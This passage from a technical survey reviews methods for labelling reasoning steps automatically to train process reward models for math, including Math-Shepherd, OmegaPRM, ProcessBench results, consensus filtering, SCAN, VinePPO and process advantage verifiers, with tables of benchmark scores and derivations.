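With these made-up values, four completions also give better labels than eight. On harder problems the best number would be higher, because correct steps would have lower values and need more attempts to produce a success. Soft labels, by contrast, get closer to the true value with more completions, and in the same check they moved steadily closer to the hand labels. Even so, reward models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

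The 86% figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, and it doesn't describe the training labels. Those came from a much smaller completer, with eight completions per step, and most of the solutions were for the harder MATH problems. Accuracy also depends on how many steps are correct. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct, so labelling every step correct would be 73% accurate.

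In the check, sampling worked better than earlier automatic methods. Sampling with a completer of 13 billion parameters was 85% accurate, while comparing each step with the steps of a reference solution was 61% to 76% accurate. Larger completers produced better labels. The researchers found that the labels got worse when they removed the test questions from the completer's training data, and concluded that a completer should see the questions in advance. But a completer that remembers an answer could also reach it after a wrong step.

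Zhang and colleagues later found that labels of this kind locate errors poorly, but researchers still use them. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of software testing, people reviewed 450 step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. Reviewing existing labels tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. The study's rule also labels most steps relative to the value before them, which brings it closer to advantage.

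### Reranking and training results

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to choose the best of 256 solutions to each problem. The table compares its accuracy with that of majority voting and an outcome reward model.

| Model writing the solutions | Test | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
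| LLaMA2-70B | MATH500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| LLemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

These were strong results for open models in 2023. The gain over an outcome reward model was about one point on GSM8K and two to four points on MATH500. The size of the reward model also mattered, since a small one ranking a large generator's solutions did worse than majority voting.

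Wang, Li and colleagues also used the reward model to train Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward after every step. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a reward only at the end, it reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. The reward model was then less useful for ranking the trained model's solutions to MATH500 problems. Using it to select solutions gave 41.1% accuracy, below the 42.3% from majority voting. The researchers suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise a stronger model.

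On MATH, the automatic labels also produced a better reward model than the human labels in PRM800K did. But the automatic dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from models similar to those in the test, while PRM800K contains solutions by a version of GPT-4. The result therefore doesn't show that each automatic label was better than a human one.

On one problem from a Hungarian school exam, the step scores corrected a ranking error by the outcome reward model. The problem asks for the 13th term of a sequence, which is −18. The outcome reward model scored a solution ending in −8 at 0.84 and a correct one at 0.73. The second step of the wrong solution gives the sum of six terms as $90 + 15d$ instead of $108 + 15d$, where $d$ is the common difference. Math-Shepherd scored this step at 0.53 and later steps at 0.38, so the wrong solution ranked below the correct one.

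### Finding the first error by halving

Sampling after every step is wasteful if the aim is only to find the first mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search. It starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and samples completions from the midpoint. If any completion reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and repeats the process on the second half. If none does, it repeats the process on the first half.

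Suppose a solution has 16 steps and its first error is in step 11.

| Completions start after | Result of 8 completions | Where the first error must be |
|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | At least one succeeds | Steps 9 to 16 |
| Step 12 | None succeeds | Steps 9 to 12 |
| Step 10 | At least one succeeds | Steps 11 to 12 |
| Step 11 | None succeeds | Step 11 |

The search takes four checks and 32 completions, whereas sampling after each of the first 15 steps would take 120 completions. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the search saves more on longer solutions.

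The method assumes that at least one completion succeeds from every correct prefix and that none succeeds from a prefix containing an error. Suppose instead that each completion has a 10% chance of recovering from the error in step 11. The check after step 12 then has a 0.57 probability of finding at least one success, in which case the search moves to steps 13 to 16 and no longer considers step 11. To identify step 11, the search needs all eight completions to fail after step 12 and another eight to fail after step 11, which happens only about 19% of the time, even if the other two checks give the right results. The search still outputs a step when it is wrong, so its output doesn't reveal the mistake. It can also identify a correct step as the error if that step leaves a problem so hard that all eight completions fail.

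To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each question 32 times and removed the questions it always or never solved. They also stopped dividing a solution once a piece was shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution, regardless of where the boundaries fell, because they thought meaningful step boundaries were unnecessary for training.

OmegaPRM stores its completions in a tree, so a failed completion from one search can become the next solution to search. It favours failures that follow a prefix with a high value, since the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labelled examples, 75 times the 200,000 produced by sampling after every step. Halving accounts for only part of this difference, since it cuts the checks in a 16-step solution from 15 to four. Much of the rest presumably comes from reusing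 completions. Reuse also means that many examples share the same opening steps, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

The researchers kept 1.5 million examples and trained a reward model on soft labels. In a small test, soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy in classifying steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Wang, Li and colleagues, however, had found little difference between the two when ranking solutions. With the new reward model, Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from voting among 64 solutions, which reached 67.2% without a reward model. Weighting the votes with a reward model trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and using one trained on Math-Shepherd's data gave 67.2%.

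### Adaptive sampling

Another way to save completions is to use more of them where the value is uncertain. To estimate a value $p$ with a standard error of $\varepsilon$, the number of completions must be

$$N = \frac{p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating a prefix's value with a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 completions if the value is 0.5 but only 9 if it is 0.1 or 0.9. A fixed number of completions per prefix is therefore too many for prefixes that nearly always succeed or fail, or too few for those in between.

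Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, start with six completions per prefix. They sort the completions into three groups by length and by how confident the model was in writing them, then sample more, up to a total of 32, until the estimate is certain enough in every group. Prefixes with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 completions on average, those below 0.2 received 6.9, and those above 0.8 received 7.1.

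The final estimate weights each group's success rate by its number of completions. If group $j$ has $s_j$ successes in $n_j$ completions, and $n$ is the total number of completions, then

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n} \cdot \frac{s_j}{n_j} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{n},$$

which is the ordinary share of completions that succeed. The groups therefore affect when sampling stops, but not how the successes are counted.

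This allocation suits soft labels, which Ma and colleagues use, but would work poorly for hard labels. A hard label depends on whether the value is zero or slightly above it, and adaptive sampling stops early when the value is near zero.

The researchers compared their reward model with one trained on PRM800K from the same family of base models. When used to choose among solutions written by a small Llama model, their reward model reached 59.9% on MATH500 and 13.9% on a set of olympiad problems, while the PRM800K one reached 56.6% and 12.3%. However, they say their training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, so part of the gain on MATH500 may come from familiarity with the test problems.

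## The Qwen team's test of whether sampled labels find wrong steps

Most of the evidence for sampled labels comes from tests in which a reward model picks among finished solutions. A reward model can do well on such a test without being able to locate the mistake in a wrong solution. Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, applied the Math-Shepherd method to about 500,000 problems, sampling six to eight solutions to each problem and eight completions after every step. Their reward model was much worse at locating mistakes than one trained on a smaller set of human labels, and switching between hard and soft labels made no difference. In January 2025 they published an explanation and experiments to test it.

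### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Zhang and colleagues argue that a process reward model should assess whether a step is correct, but that training on sampled labels makes it predict the step's value, which also depends on the completer.

A sampled label can miss a wrong step because the completer may still reach the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution with an obvious error in its sixth step, which the completer repairs as it continues. A completer can also reach the right answer by a lucky guess, without repairing the error. Bachmann and colleagues later saw lucky guesses in value curves for competition problems.

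A completer can also fail after a correct step, because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. Suppose that a solution to a hard problem is correct throughout, but that the value is only 0.2 after each of its first four steps. All eight completions fail from any one of these prefixes with a probability of 0.17. The chance that at least one of the four steps receives a bad label is therefore

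$$1 - (1 - 0.8^8)^4 \approx 0.52.$$

The first bad label marks the supposed error, so the training data would record a mistake in more than half of such solutions.

### ProcessBench

To measure how well a reward model finds mistakes, the researchers used *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test that the Qwen team had released a month earlier. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. For each solution, the model under test must name the earliest wrong step or declare every step correct. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is hard to say whether a valid derivation from a wrong number is correct.

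The original solutions used blank lines inconsistently, so the researchers had a language model divide them again into more even steps. Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions.

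The annotators did not always find it easy to tell whether a step was correct, even with reference solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that the researchers kept and that contained an error, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 95.9% of correct GSM8K solutions.

The benchmark's score combines two accuracies. Let $a_{\text{flawed}}$ be the share of solutions containing an error in which the model names exactly the right step, and $a_{\text{sound}}$ the share of fully correct solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean,

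$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_{\text{flawed}}\, a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}},$$

which is usually given as a percentage and averaged over the four sets of problems. A model that accepts everything scores zero. One that accepts 95% of sound solutions but finds only 4% of errors scores 7.7.

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Many of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

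| Source of the problems | Solutions with right answers | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The exact shares depend on the mix of models and on which solutions were kept after annotation. But the shares rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, which makes sampled labels less reliable on hard problems, where they would be most useful. If half of a model's right answers on hard problems come from flawed reasoning, a completion that ends in the right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were correct.

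### Four sets of labels

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. The first was the public Math-Shepherd dataset, and the second came from their own sampling, with stronger completers. For the third, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each step of the same 860,000 solutions. The fourth was PRM800K, which humans labeled. The last column of the table gives the results of a test in which each reward model chose one of eight solutions to every problem.

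| Labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Accuracy choosing from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Team's own sampling | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

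The team's sampled labels compare most directly with the judging model's labels, because both describe the same solutions. The judging model's labels gave an average F1 6.4 points higher. The human labels cover different solutions, which a version of GPT-4 wrote for MATH problems only. That should have been a disadvantage on a test made of Qwen and Llama solutions, many of them to harder problems. The human labels still gave the best result with the least data, which makes their lead more convincing.

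Models trained on sampled labels did best on GSM8K, where solutions with right answers rarely contain wrong steps. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on the team's own sampled labels found the exact error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions. It also accepted only 41.3% of sound solutions, as one would expect if completions often failed after correct steps. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 93.8% of the sound solutions but found only 7.4% of the errors.

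### Why the selection test reversed the ranking

Best-of-N selection samples N solutions and keeps the one that a reward model ranks highest. With eight solutions per problem, the reward model trained on the team's sampled labels scored higher than those trained on the judge's labels or human labels (last column of the table). None of the reward models did as well as majority voting, which reached 66.2%. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7%, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the eight.

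The differences in selection accuracy are small. Sampled labels led human labels by one point on average across seven tests, and more than two thirds of that lead came from one test, Minerva Math. Human labels were slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. It is safer to conclude that sampled labels did no worse in selection than that they did better. Either result contrasts sharply with ProcessBench, where sampled labels trailed by 16 points.

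Zhang and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that best-of-N selection is judged only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step counts as much as a sound one. A reward model that detects the false step may give that solution a lower score and select another with a wrong answer, so a reward model that misses the step is more likely to keep the right answer. They also checked right answers from the model that wrote the eight solutions, and again found more flawed reasoning on harder problems.

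The Qwen team then measured how often reward models find the wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right, using the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench. Averaged over the four sources, Math-Shepherd's public reward model found the wrong step 13.9% of the time. The team's model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it 3.8% of the time, and its model trained on human labels found it 38.2% of the time. The averages give the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, but the three models rank in the same order on the three larger sets.

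Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in a solution each reward model gives its lowest score. That score matters most for selection, since the usual ways to rate a solution are to multiply its step scores or take the lowest. For four public models, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that these models had shifted towards judging final answers because their developers had optimised them for best-of-N selection.

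The labels alone could produce part of this pattern. A model that predicted value perfectly would give the last step of every wrong solution a score of 0, the lowest possible, even if nobody had tuned it for selection.

If each step's score is a forecast of success, multiplying the scores makes little sense, because each forecast already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last step's score for models trained on sampled labels, and their own models did better this way. Math-Shepherd's public model did slightly better with the lowest score (64.5%) than with the last (64.1%). A process reward model that rates solutions by their last step is functioning as an outcome reward model.

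Value may still be the better guide when a model chooses its next step during a search. In an appendix, the researchers note that picking the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and they suggest combining correctness with value. They object to using value, a forecast of the final outcome, to judge whether a step is correct.

### Keeping the labels that agree

To improve the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if sampling and the judging model placed the first error at the same step, a procedure they call consensus filtering. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, a reward model trained on these did far better than one trained on all the sampled labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Accuracy in best-of-8 selection hardly changed.

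The filter probably works because the two methods tend to make different mistakes, so they are unlikely to pick the same wrong location by chance. A completer may repair an error that the judge detects, and the judge may wrongly flag a step from which completions succeed. The filter may also discard many examples with subtle errors, because the methods are most likely to disagree on those.

Zhang and colleagues also compared hard and soft labels on a larger dataset of three million solutions, of which 1.5 million passed the filter. The two kinds of label gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues reason that a soft label lowers a correct step's score whenever the completer fails later, and that noise in the unfiltered data had hidden this effect. They also tried requiring more than one successful completion before labelling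 a step as good. Each stricter threshold made the reward model worse, both at finding errors and at selecting solutions.

The team released two reward models trained on filtered data, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The smaller scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and the larger 78.3. In solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the smaller model found the error 54% of the time and the larger 58%. The judging model scored only 61.2 when prompted to find errors itself, so the reward models do more than imitate it.

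Better error detection brought smaller gains in selecting solutions. With eight solutions per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 67.6%, 1.4 points above majority voting. With 64 solutions per problem, on a partly different set of tests, it reached 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for majority voting.

### Cleaner labels from sampling

Other researchers have tried to make sampled labels more accurate without relying on such a large judge. Sun and colleagues kept a threshold but adjusted it for the problem's difficulty. They divide the value after a step by the value of the bare problem, and count the step as correct if the ratio is above 0.5. A correct step on a hard problem can then pass despite a low value. But the slip in the worked example about multiples of 3 and 5 would also pass, because the value after it is 0.30 and the value of the bare problem is 0.40, a ratio of 0.75.

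With 50,000 labelled steps, their method reached 38.0% accuracy on MATH500 when choosing among 128 solutions by a small Gemma model, compared with 34.6% for Math-Shepherd's labels and 35.8% for the human labels. This is again a selection test, so it doesn't show whether the reward model finds errors.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (September 2025) argue that consensus filtering mostly passes on the judge's skill, and they wanted to know what sampling could achieve alone. They first had four small models label the ProcessBench solutions by sampling, and compared the labels with the human annotations. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved. With a stronger completer, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems that the completer usually solved, because it could repair the first mistake and failed only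 after more had accumulated. On these problems, the labels were usually close to the true error but often missed the exact step.

Their method, SCAN, makes use of these patterns:

1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems. The share with right answers is its self-confidence on that problem.
2. On problems with high self-confidence, solutions with right answers count as correct throughout, without further sampling.
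3. On the same problems, the model writes eight completions after each step of the solutions with wrong answers. The first step from which no completion succeeds marks the error.
4. Because the true error may lie slightly earlier, the two steps before the marked one receive soft labels. Steps before those receive hard labels.

If a share $c_t$ of completions succeeds after step $t$, and $q$ is the self-confidence on the problem, the soft label is

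$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{q},\, 1\right).$$

Suppose the model solves a problem 80% of the time, and two of eight completions started just before the marked error succeed. The label is 0.25 / 0.80, or about 0.31, whereas the any-success rule would give 1. Dividing by self-confidence also makes labels from weak and strong completers more comparable.

With 101,000 training examples, SCAN scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, just above the 56.5 from training on human labels. Adding examples from two other models raised the total to 197,000 and the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points, but they measure it from the 19.9 that the untrained model scored when prompted to act as a judge. The gain is about 30 points over the same model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and 19 points over training on the Qwen team's larger sampled dataset.

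SCAN is also weaker on hard problems, which its average doesn't show. Its lead over the model trained on human labels comes from GSM8K, where it scored 80.9 against 68.2, and to a lesser extent from MATH. On OlympiadBench it scored 45.9 against 50.7. It found more of the errors there, but it accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions, against 87.3% for the other model.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) later applied SCAN to Math-Shepherd's data and obtained 29.1, compared with 27.8 for plain sampled labels. This suggests that much of SCAN's original gain came from its choice of problems and solutions, which are largely fixed in an existing dataset.

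Jia and colleagues also propose a method that needs no completions. It learns only from whether each solution's final answer is right, and it assumes that a solution fails if any step is wrong. It reached 40.2 on the same data, after they tuned one setting on the MATH part of ProcessBench, and they acknowledge that it still trails models trained on human step labels. In a separate experiment, they replaced final answers with a record of whether human annotators had found any error in the solution. The method then came close to a model trained on every step label, which suggests that solutions with right answers but wrong steps are a large part of the problem.

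In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) address repairs directly. They use a judging model with 7 billion parameters to check whether each successful completion later corrects the step under test. If it does, they count the completion as a failure for that step. This doesn't fix the labels of correct steps after which the completer fails for other reasons. For those, they train a reward model on the corrected labels. Where its prediction differs from a label by more than a set amount, they replace the label with the prediction. They then retrain the model and repeat the process.

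| Training data | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy choosing from 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampled labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discounting repairs | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After refining the labels | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Majority voting scored 75.8% in the same selection test, so a 27-point gain in finding errors was only enough to match it. Still, the judge can't have supplied the whole improvement, because the same model scored only 32.6 in Zheng and colleagues' tests when asked to find errors itself. Noticing that a later passage revises an earlier one is presumably easier than finding errors.

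On steps from PRM800K, with a 7-billion-parameter completer, discounting repairs raised the sampled labels' agreement with the human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%, so nearly a third were still wrong. The later refinement relies on the reward model being right more often than the labels it overrules. Otherwise, each round of training could reinforce the model's mistakes.

### Scores in 2026

Models trained on cleaner sampled labels have roughly matched those trained on human labels in average score, but models that also learn from a strong judge have scored considerably higher. The table lists average scores calculated with ProcessBench's own formula.

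| Model | Main source of supervision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's public model, 7 billion | Sampled labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen team's comparison model, 7 billion | Human labels | 56.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | Sampled labels with repairs discounted | 57.4 |
| Ding and colleagues, 7 billion | Sampled labels with SCAN | 59.1 |
| Qwen team's released model, 7 billion | Sampled labels that agree with a judge | 73.5 |
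| Qwen team's released model, 72 billion | Sampled labels that agree with a judge | 78.3 |
| GPRM, 14 billion | A teacher model's analyses and human labels | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | None specific to the task | 87.9 |

In the most recent entry, *GPRM* (November 2026), Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained a model to write an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. Its input includes its verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later ones. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3, slightly above the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model. In their tests, including the later steps cut the share of misplaced errors from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because the model stopped treating exploratory detours as mistakes. This complicates the idea that correctness concerns only the present step, since a reader may need the rest of the solution to tell an error from a detour.

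OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini still has the highest score in these comparisons. Zheng and colleagues tested it in December 2024 by simply asking it to find the error. None of the comparisons includes the strongest models of 2026, which may score higher.

In *OPV* (December 2025), Wu, Kong and colleagues already considered ProcessBench close to saturated. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 80.3 for naming the exact wrong step and 94.2 for noticing that a solution contained an error. They calculate F1 differently, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. They attribute the high scores to the benchmark's age, because its solutions come from models that did not reason at length and made more elementary mistakes. On their own test, which uses summarised solutions from newer models, gpt-oss-120b scored 64.1 for the exact step and 75.4 for noticing any error.

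## VinePPO and process advantage verifiers in training

Math-Shepherd and its successors use rollouts to train a separate model that scores solutions. Rollouts can also guide the training of the model that writes the solutions, where they address the credit assignment problem, an old difficulty in reinforcement learning. A model may write dozens of steps before it receives a single reward for its final answer, and the training algorithm has to determine which steps to make more or less likely.

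### One reward for many steps

Most of these algorithms use a policy gradient. Once the model has finished a solution, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is the text before it and $\hat{A}_t$ is the credit that the token receives. Positive credit makes the token more likely in that position, and negative credit makes it less likely.

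GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model write several solutions to the same problem. It credits every token in a solution with that solution's reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the value of each prefix. In the version that Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned, a token's credit is the final reward minus the predicted value of the prefix before it. A third option is to credit each step with its advantage. The table applies all three to the worked example about multiples of 3 and 5, assuming exact values and a group average of 0.40, and omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

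| Step | Reward minus group average | Reward minus value before the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2. Plan | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.35 |
| 3. Slip | +0.60 | +0.25 | −0.45 |
| 4. Correction | +0.60 | +0.70 | +0.60 |
| 5. Final answer | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Because this trace ended in the right answer, the first two methods reward the slip. This error averages out over many solutions. Only 30% of the solutions that contain the slip at this point reach the right answer, so its average credit in the second column would be 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.45, the same as its advantage. The first column also leads to the same average update, because subtracting the same number from the credit of every possible next step doesn't change how the steps compare. Accurate step scores therefore make each update less noisy without changing its average direction.

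### How VinePPO scores steps

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues first released in 2024, keeps the PPO algorithm but replaces the value network with rollouts. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 64 problems.
2. The software cuts each solution into steps. GSM8K solutions split at line breaks. MATH solutions also split at punctuation outside formulas, and steps longer than 100 characters split again at places such as equals signs.
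3. The current model writes nine rollouts from each boundary to estimate the value there.
4. Every token in a step receives the step's estimated advantage as its credit.
5. PPO updates the model from the original solutions. The rollouts serve only to estimate values.

If solutions have eight steps on average, each round needs about 37,000 rollouts.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists VinePPO as a token-level method and gives its credit as the final reward minus the value of the prefix. The VinePPO paper uses tokens as the unit when it sets up the theory, which may explain the label. But it then groups the tokens in each reasoning step and computes one advantage for all of them, subtracting the value before the step from the value after it. The survey's formula would give the slip a score of +0.25, while the paper's would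 give it −0.45.

One of the paper's examples gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model proposed to find $f(x)$ when $x = 4$ instead of the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, and this step scored −0.6. In another solution, two routine steps in adding fractions scored −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a mistake or an insight. A single unlucky batch of rollouts from the point between the two steps would produce the same pattern, so the dip may not be real. Most steps scored close to zero.

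### The test of the value network

To find out why PPO's value network was worth replacing, the researchers tested whether it could identify the best next step. They had the model write five possible next steps from the same prefix, estimated reference values with 256 rollouts per prefix, and checked whether the network gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. For most of training, it did so barely more often than the one time in five expected from random guessing, while the estimates from VinePPO's rollouts usually identified the best step. The network still looked well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variance in values.

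These two results are compatible because a network can account for most of the variance by recognising which problems are easy and which solutions have already gone wrong, even if it cannot compare continuations of the same prefix. The network's errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it relies on memorisation for the opening steps, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to later steps, which are more varied.

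They also counted how often each estimate fell within 0.05 of the reference value. The network reached 65% by the end of training, while VinePPO's rollouts stayed between 70% and 90%. Nine rollouts can't estimate a true value of 0.5 to within 0.05, because the closest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the prefixes must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where a few rollouts are enough.

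### Accuracy and cost

The researchers trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on GSM8K. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods in all four combinations of model and dataset, and its lead was larger on MATH. It also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy, which suggests that it relied less on memorising the training problems.

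| Comparison with PPO on MATH | 1.1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per update, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per update, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time, as reported | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

Each VinePPO update took longer, but it needed so many fewer updates that it finished sooner. The figures are consistent for the larger model, but for the smaller one the average times imply a speedup of about 1.9 times, not 3.0. VinePPO also needs no value network, which took up 112 gigabytes of memory for the 7-billion-parameter model.

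Accuracy on MATH rose as the researchers increased the number of rollouts per prefix from one to three to nine, and the improvement made up for the extra sampling time. Even a single rollout gave a usable signal, although it can only estimate a value as 0 or 1.

Kazemnejad and colleagues treat the comparison with PPO as a test of value estimates alone. But in their formulas, PPO subtracted a predicted value from the final reward, while VinePPO subtracted each estimated value from the next one. Some of VinePPO's gain may come from this difference.

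### Why a second model should continue the solution

Setlur and colleagues, working at the same time, argued for taking the rollouts from a different model. They call the model in training the base policy and the model that completes its partial solutions the prover. Each step then receives the effective reward

$$V^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the base model's value after the step, $A^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the prover's advantage for the step, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

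If the prover is the base model, the second term lengthens the update without changing its direction, because the policy gradient already favours steps in proportion to the base model's advantage. Setlur and colleagues describe VinePPO as this special case and argue that the right prover would bring larger gains. Their argument assumes exact values, whereas VinePPO's gains come from estimating values better than a value network does. The two claims are therefore compatible. The researchers didn't compare the methods on the same models.

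The choice of prover matters because a very strong model succeeds whether or not the step was useful, and a very weak one fails either way. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write a useful step, after which it succeeds 40% of the time, or a poor one, after which it succeeds 20% of the time. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the base model try $K$ times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the base model's value is $p$, this prover's value is

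$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

The table compares four provers on these two steps. The figures for the much weaker model are invented.

| Prover | Value before | After useful step | After poor step | Advantage of useful step | Advantage of poor step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.59 | +0.11 | −0.17 |
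| Best of 32 attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gap between the two steps is 0.28 with four attempts, compared with 0.20 for the base model alone, and falls to nearly zero with 32 attempts.

Separating the steps isn't enough, because a prover could separate them in the wrong order. A model that can only finish solutions by one method might score a good step towards another method as harmful. Setlur and colleagues combine the two requirements in a lower bound on how much one small update improves the base model. Leaving out constants, the bound is

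$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is large when the prover's scores differ widely among the steps that the base model might write. The second is positive when steps that score higher under the prover also tend to score higher under the base model, and negative when they tend to score lower. A good prover therefore gives the base model's steps different scores without conflicting too much with the base model's own scores. The last lines of the paper's proof have a minus sign before the second term, but the line they follow from has a plus, which the paper's explanation also requires.

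In the example, the two terms add up to about 0.034 when the prover is the best of four attempts and 0.020 when it is the base model. For the other two provers, the sum is about 0.001 or less. The condition does not require the prover to be better at mathematics than the base model, so a weaker model can help to train a stronger one if it succeeds more often after the stronger model's good steps than after its bad ones.

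### Search and training with a prover

Running a prover after every step would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues trained models, called process advantage verifiers, to predict the prover's advantages. For each base model, they collected more than 300,000 prefixes, estimated the value of each with 20 rollouts, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict these values. The formula above converts a predicted value for the base model into one for several attempts, so they could test different numbers of attempts without sampling again.

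They first used the verifiers in beam search on MATH, with base models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The base model proposed three next steps for each partial solution, and the search kept those with the highest effective reward. The search was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing among them with an outcome reward model. The paper's estimates of the reduction in computation range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10.

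That comparison changes both the search method and the score. Using the verifier only to choose among complete solutions gained about 4 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, so the search accounts for much of the improvement. Beam search with the base model's value alone is a closer test of the score, and it needed about eight times as much computation to do as well.

Provers of intermediate strength worked best, as the theory predicts. For the smallest base model, a prover given four attempts worked better than one given two or 32. When the three base models served as provers for one another, the 9-billion-parameter model was the best prover for the 27-billion-parameter model.

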